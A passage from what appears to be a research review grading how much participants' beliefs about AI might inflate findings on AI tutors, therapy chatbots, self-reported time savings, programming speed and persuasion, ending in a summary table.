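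The control condition was strong, since it was a real class designed to keep students active. Every student also got a turn with the tutor, which should have limited discouragement. The students' greater motivation with the tutor is harder to interpret, because it may have come from working at their own pace or from the novelty of the tutor. One lesson is too short to show whether the excitement would fade.

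Enthusiasm for the AI tutor could not teach students physics by itself. It could only have helped by making them concentrate harder. The median learning gain was more than twice as large with the tutor as in class. Students' belief in the tutor might have contributed to a difference that large, but it probably doesn't explain all of it.

There is also some evidence that using AI does not by itself make people feel better. In *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools*, chatbots designed for tasks or learning had almost no effect on users' distress, while those designed for social conversation had a large one (0.77 standard deviations). If contact with an impressive AI were enough, both kinds should have helped. However, students probably don't expect a language tutor to improve their mood, so different expectations for each kind of chatbot could explain the results.

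### Reported time savings

Surveys of time saved have no control group and rely entirely on respondents' own estimates, which can be far off. In METR's first trial, programmers believed AI had cut the time their tasks took by 20 percent when it had increased it by 19 percent, so their estimates were off by a factor of about 1.5 (1.19 / 0.80).

If survey respondents are wrong by the same factor, a reported time saving of a third or less could mean no saving at all. Larger savings would be smaller than reported but would not disappear. In METR's later survey, for example, the median threefold speed-up would become twofold. This is a rough guide, because the factor comes from 16 programmers using tools that are now out of date.

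The trial did not show that expectations caused the programmers' error, and surveys at least avoid the refusals that undermined METR's second trial.

### Grading the findings

The table grades these findings and the main ones from earlier sections. Exposure is high if participants both knew they had an AI (or knew which condition they were in) and reported the outcome themselves. It is moderate if only one of these was true, or if both groups had something that could plausibly help. A belief effect would "overturn" a finding if it removed or reversed the main claim, rather than only shrinking the effect.

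| Finding | Exposure | Likely direction of bias | Could a plausible belief effect overturn it? | Has anyone shown that belief contributed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People rate a new AI interface above an old one | High | Towards the AI | Yes | For some interfaces |
| People with a therapy chatbot improve more than people on a waiting list | High | Towards the AI | Possibly, especially for anxiety | No |
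| A therapy chatbot does no better than ChatGPT or a workbook | Moderate | Towards the therapy chatbot, if any | Unlikely | No |
| Students learn more from an AI tutor than in class | Moderate | Towards the AI | Unlikely | No |
| Workers say that AI saves them time | High | Towards the AI | Yes, for savings of up to about a third | No, but one trial found large errors in self-reports |
| Experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with early-2025 AI | Moderate | Unclear | Possibly, since the interval starts at 2 percent | No |
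| AI did not clearly help novices finish a laboratory workflow | Moderate | Towards the AI, if any | Unlikely | No |
| AI greatly improved novices' answers to biology questions | Moderate | Towards the AI | No | No |
| Talking to an AI weakens belief in conspiracy theories | High | Towards a larger effect | Unlikely | Not directly, but removing the evidence removed most of the effect |
| AI persuades people more than skilled humans do | Moderate | Unclear, possibly against the AI | Unlikely | No |
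| Debate helps human judges more than a single adviser does | Moderate | Unclear | Possibly, if judges expected few errors | No |
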